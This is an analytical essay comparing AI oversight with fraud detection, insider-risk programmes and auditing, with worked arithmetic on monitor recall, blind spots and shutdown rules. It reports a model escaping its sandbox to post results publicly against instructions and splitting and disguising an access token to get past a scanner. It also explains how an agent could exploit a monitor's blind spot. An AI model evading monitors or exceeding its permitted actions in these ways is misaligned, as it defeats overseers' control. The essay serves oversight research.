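*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats this as an old problem. Steamboat operators and meatpackers also competed by neglecting safety, and such races stop once regulation makes companies bear the cost. The essay concedes that liability works less well when it is hard to prove what caused the harm, as is often the case on social media. Hatz's review describes one model in nuclear law, which often makes the plant's operator liable and requires insurance, usually with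 a cap on what the operator owes. AI developers have nothing comparable, so AI oversight doesn't yet meet the condition that companies bear the cost of neglecting safety.

### What an attempt costs

A card thief who gets caught loses the card, but an AI agent has nothing similar to lose, and the company that runs it pays for the computing time.

OpenAI describes what this can lead to. It had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted its results on GitHub.

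In another case, a scanner blocked the model's action because it contained an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and had its program rejoin them later. It had faced no penalty for being caught, so it tried again. Attackers had a similar advantage in Kantarcioglu and colleagues' game when disguise carried no penalty.

A company can penalize failed attempts by shutting an agent down the first time the monitor catches it. This prevents further attempts even if the threat of shutdown doesn't deter the agent. People who misuse AI are easier to deter because they can lose their accounts, money and sometimes their freedom.

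### A hundred attempts

Shutting the agent down makes a very large difference. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful attempts, each independently of the others. If an agent makes 100 attempts whatever happens, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 = about 63%

If the first catch ends all attempts, the agent can succeed only if its first attempt passes, and the chance of that is 1%.

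Both figures get worse if the monitor has a blind spot, a kind of attempt it never catches. The table assumes that the monitor still catches 99% of other attempts and that the agent chooses the kind of attempt at random each time.

| Share of attempts in the blind spot | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success before the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 2% |
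| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A company whose tests left out the blind spot would measure 99% recall in every row. In the last row, the agent has found the blind spot and uses nothing else. Shutdown doesn't help there, because the agent is never caught.

Shutdown also takes time. If 20 copies of the agent each make an attempt before staff can pause them, the chance that at least one passes is 18%, even with no blind spot.

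Better detection alone is a slow way to reach the same result. To cut the chance that any of 100 attempts succeeds to 1%, the monitor would need a recall of 99.99%. If a monitor catches all of about 300 staged attempts, its owner can be fairly confident that recall is at least 99%. To be as confident of 99.99%, the owner would need it to catch all of about 30,000. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that moving AI systems in general from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

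A strict shutdown rule also stops harmless sessions, since the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt 63% of harmless sessions that are 100 actions long. Letting the user decide whether to resume, as OpenAI does, makes false alarms less disruptive, but a user in a hurry may resume a session that the monitor was right to stop.

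### Harm that can't be undone

Banks can tolerate missing some fraud because they can refund the victim, so they care mainly about the average loss over many payments. When a harm is permanent, the important measure is the chance that it ever happens, which grows with the number of attempts.

The GitHub post shows on a small scale how a leak becomes permanent. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several contestants had already seen the method, and a series of later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt and the method was useful, but a stolen model or instructions for making a weapon would be just as hard to take back.

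The most extreme version of this worry appears in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. If they are right, a record of limited losses shouldn't reassure anyone, because it includes only misses that people survived.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They think a company won't trust an AI system with important decisions until the system has behaved well in less important ones. But they allow for exceptions. A company whose agent controlled almost every consumer device could do enormous damage before it went out of business, and an agent that escaped and copied itself might not fit the usual pattern of accidents.

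The OpenAI model is partial evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's point about gradual trust, because the company's earlier tests had missed the model's failures. But OpenAI had limited the model's use, which fits their point, and it found the failures before giving more people access.

### What a developer can do that a bank can't

A bank can't pause all its fraudsters, examine how they think, retrain them and release them under supervision, but OpenAI did roughly that with its model. It withdrew access and built new tests from the failures. It also found that the model was worse at retaining its instructions during long sessions, and that training it to retain them improved its behavior. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

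The best reason to expect AI oversight to do better than fraud detection is that a developer can run the model it is worried about through thousands of situations overnight, whereas a bank has to wait for criminals to show what they will do next. Martin and Mercer (2025) note in *I'm Sorry Dave* that language models, unlike people, are endlessly patient test subjects.

The advantage has limits. Replaying an incident doesn't reproduce it exactly, because the model may act differently the second time. Retraining can also hide a problem. If a developer trains a model until the monitor stops raising alerts, the model may have learned to behave well or only to avoid what the monitor detects, and the monitor's score would be the same either way. Developers also can't withdraw a model after publishing it for anyone to download.

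Most organisations that use AI have few of these powers because they rent the model. Barrett and colleagues worked through the example of an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its safety-critical code. It would help the company to build its argument on the developer's safety case for the model, but developers don't currently make their safety cases available.

### Layered defences or an arms race

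Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known hopeful reading of the fraud record. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing, so they would put the main defences elsewhere. Email filters, browser warnings, operating-system security features and staff training can all stop an attack after the email is written. Defenders developed these layers over decades against human attackers and can use AI to strengthen them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same layers to protect against misaligned AI.

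The national figures fit this reading. UK losses stayed fairly steady even though most of the phishing detectors that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on messages written by language models, so one weak layer evidently doesn't always lead to large losses. But many of the layers exist to keep out outsiders, such as a thief sending an email, and an AI agent working inside a company's systems may already be past most of them.

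oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to a different step. In her view, Narayanan and Kapoor go too quickly from the observation that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that it is like earlier technologies. She also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Slow adoption would give defenders time, but it wouldn't by itself make a monitor any better at understanding a model more capable than itself.

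The pessimistic reading is that no defence lasts. Martin and Mercer, who come from personnel security and AI research, call protection against insiders an arms race. They warn that organisations tend to underestimate hidden wrongdoing because they take a lack of evidence to mean that nothing is happening. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 fits their view. Less than a month after describing its improved safeguards, the company was strengthening them again, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

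An arms race can go on for a long time without the defender losing, however, as it did in Dalvi's repeated spam game.

The other half of the pessimistic reading is that blocked harm moves elsewhere, as some UK fraud apparently moved to international payments. This lesson applies almost unchanged to people who misuse AI, because they can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. An agent whose only fault is trying too hard to finish its task may also look for another route when the monitor blocks it, as the model with the split token did, but unlike those people, it can't switch to another company. If the developer closes all the routes or ends the task, the harm can't move elsewhere.

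### Insider fraud as a closer comparison

An AI agent is more like a dishonest employee than an outsider such as a card thief, because it has legitimate access and often knows how the organisation works. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "person" becomes "entity".

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, call the risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. Under the official US definitions, harm by an insider doesn't have to be deliberate, so a careless agent counts too. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both.

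The largest study of insider fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), gives some idea of how long such harm can stay hidden. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses*, and 43% of cases came to light through a tip. More than half of the tips came from employees.

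The losses look quite different from those in card fraud. The median was $104,000, but a few enormous cases raised the average to about $1.46 million, 14 times as much. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* reports that frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. So losses from insider fraud aren't reliably small, and early detection matters a great deal. The study includes only discovered frauds, so the typical fraud may last longer than 12 months.

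Some safeguards against staff fraud don't carry over to AI. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters, and 54% of cases went to law enforcement. Neither threat would do much to deter an AI agent, and Martin and Mercer say it is unclear who should answer for what an agent does. Tips from colleagues may not carry over either. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check one another, much as colleagues notice odd behaviour, but such models may make the same mistakes.

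Other practices transfer well. Most known insider threats developed after the person joined, so checking people only at the start isn't enough. The same is true of AI agents, which can change after deployment when their owner updates them, developers gradually rewrite their instructions or an attacker inserts new ones into their input. Employees also tend to accumulate access rights as they change roles, and companies can prevent this with agents by regularly removing access the agents no longer need.

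Insider fraud resembles the problem of overseeing AI more closely than card fraud does, but this comparison has gaps too. Barrett and colleagues found that guidance on human insiders leaves out some risks from AI, such as a person and an AI system acting together. There is also much less evidence about which defences work against insiders than about which work against card fraud. Martin and Mercer call the research on insider risk "flimsy", for people as well as for AI.

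### Auditing

Fraud detectors and insider programmes look for wrongdoing, but auditors also check whether work is correct. This matters for AI because an honest agent can produce a wrong result. An auditor compares a sample of a company's records with outside evidence, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance. Auditing doesn't require anyone to complain, so it suits work where most mistakes have no obvious victim.

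Auditing matters most where the stakes are high. Falsified financial statements made up only 6% of the cases in ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), a version of the same study, but their median loss was $1 million. The median loss was $100,000 for theft and misuse of company assets, which occurred in 90% of cases.

An audit of AI work would need evidence that the audited model didn't produce. An auditor could test software by running it on new data. Checking a research finding might require repeating the experiment, which could cost as much as the original work.

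Auditors also need to be independent and, as the TD Bank case showed, someone has to act on what they find. Hatz describes proposals for AI in which private firms would audit a developer's management and security under public supervision, while a public body would test the most safety-critical models itself. The public body would then have its own evidence about the models and would not have to rely on the developer's account.
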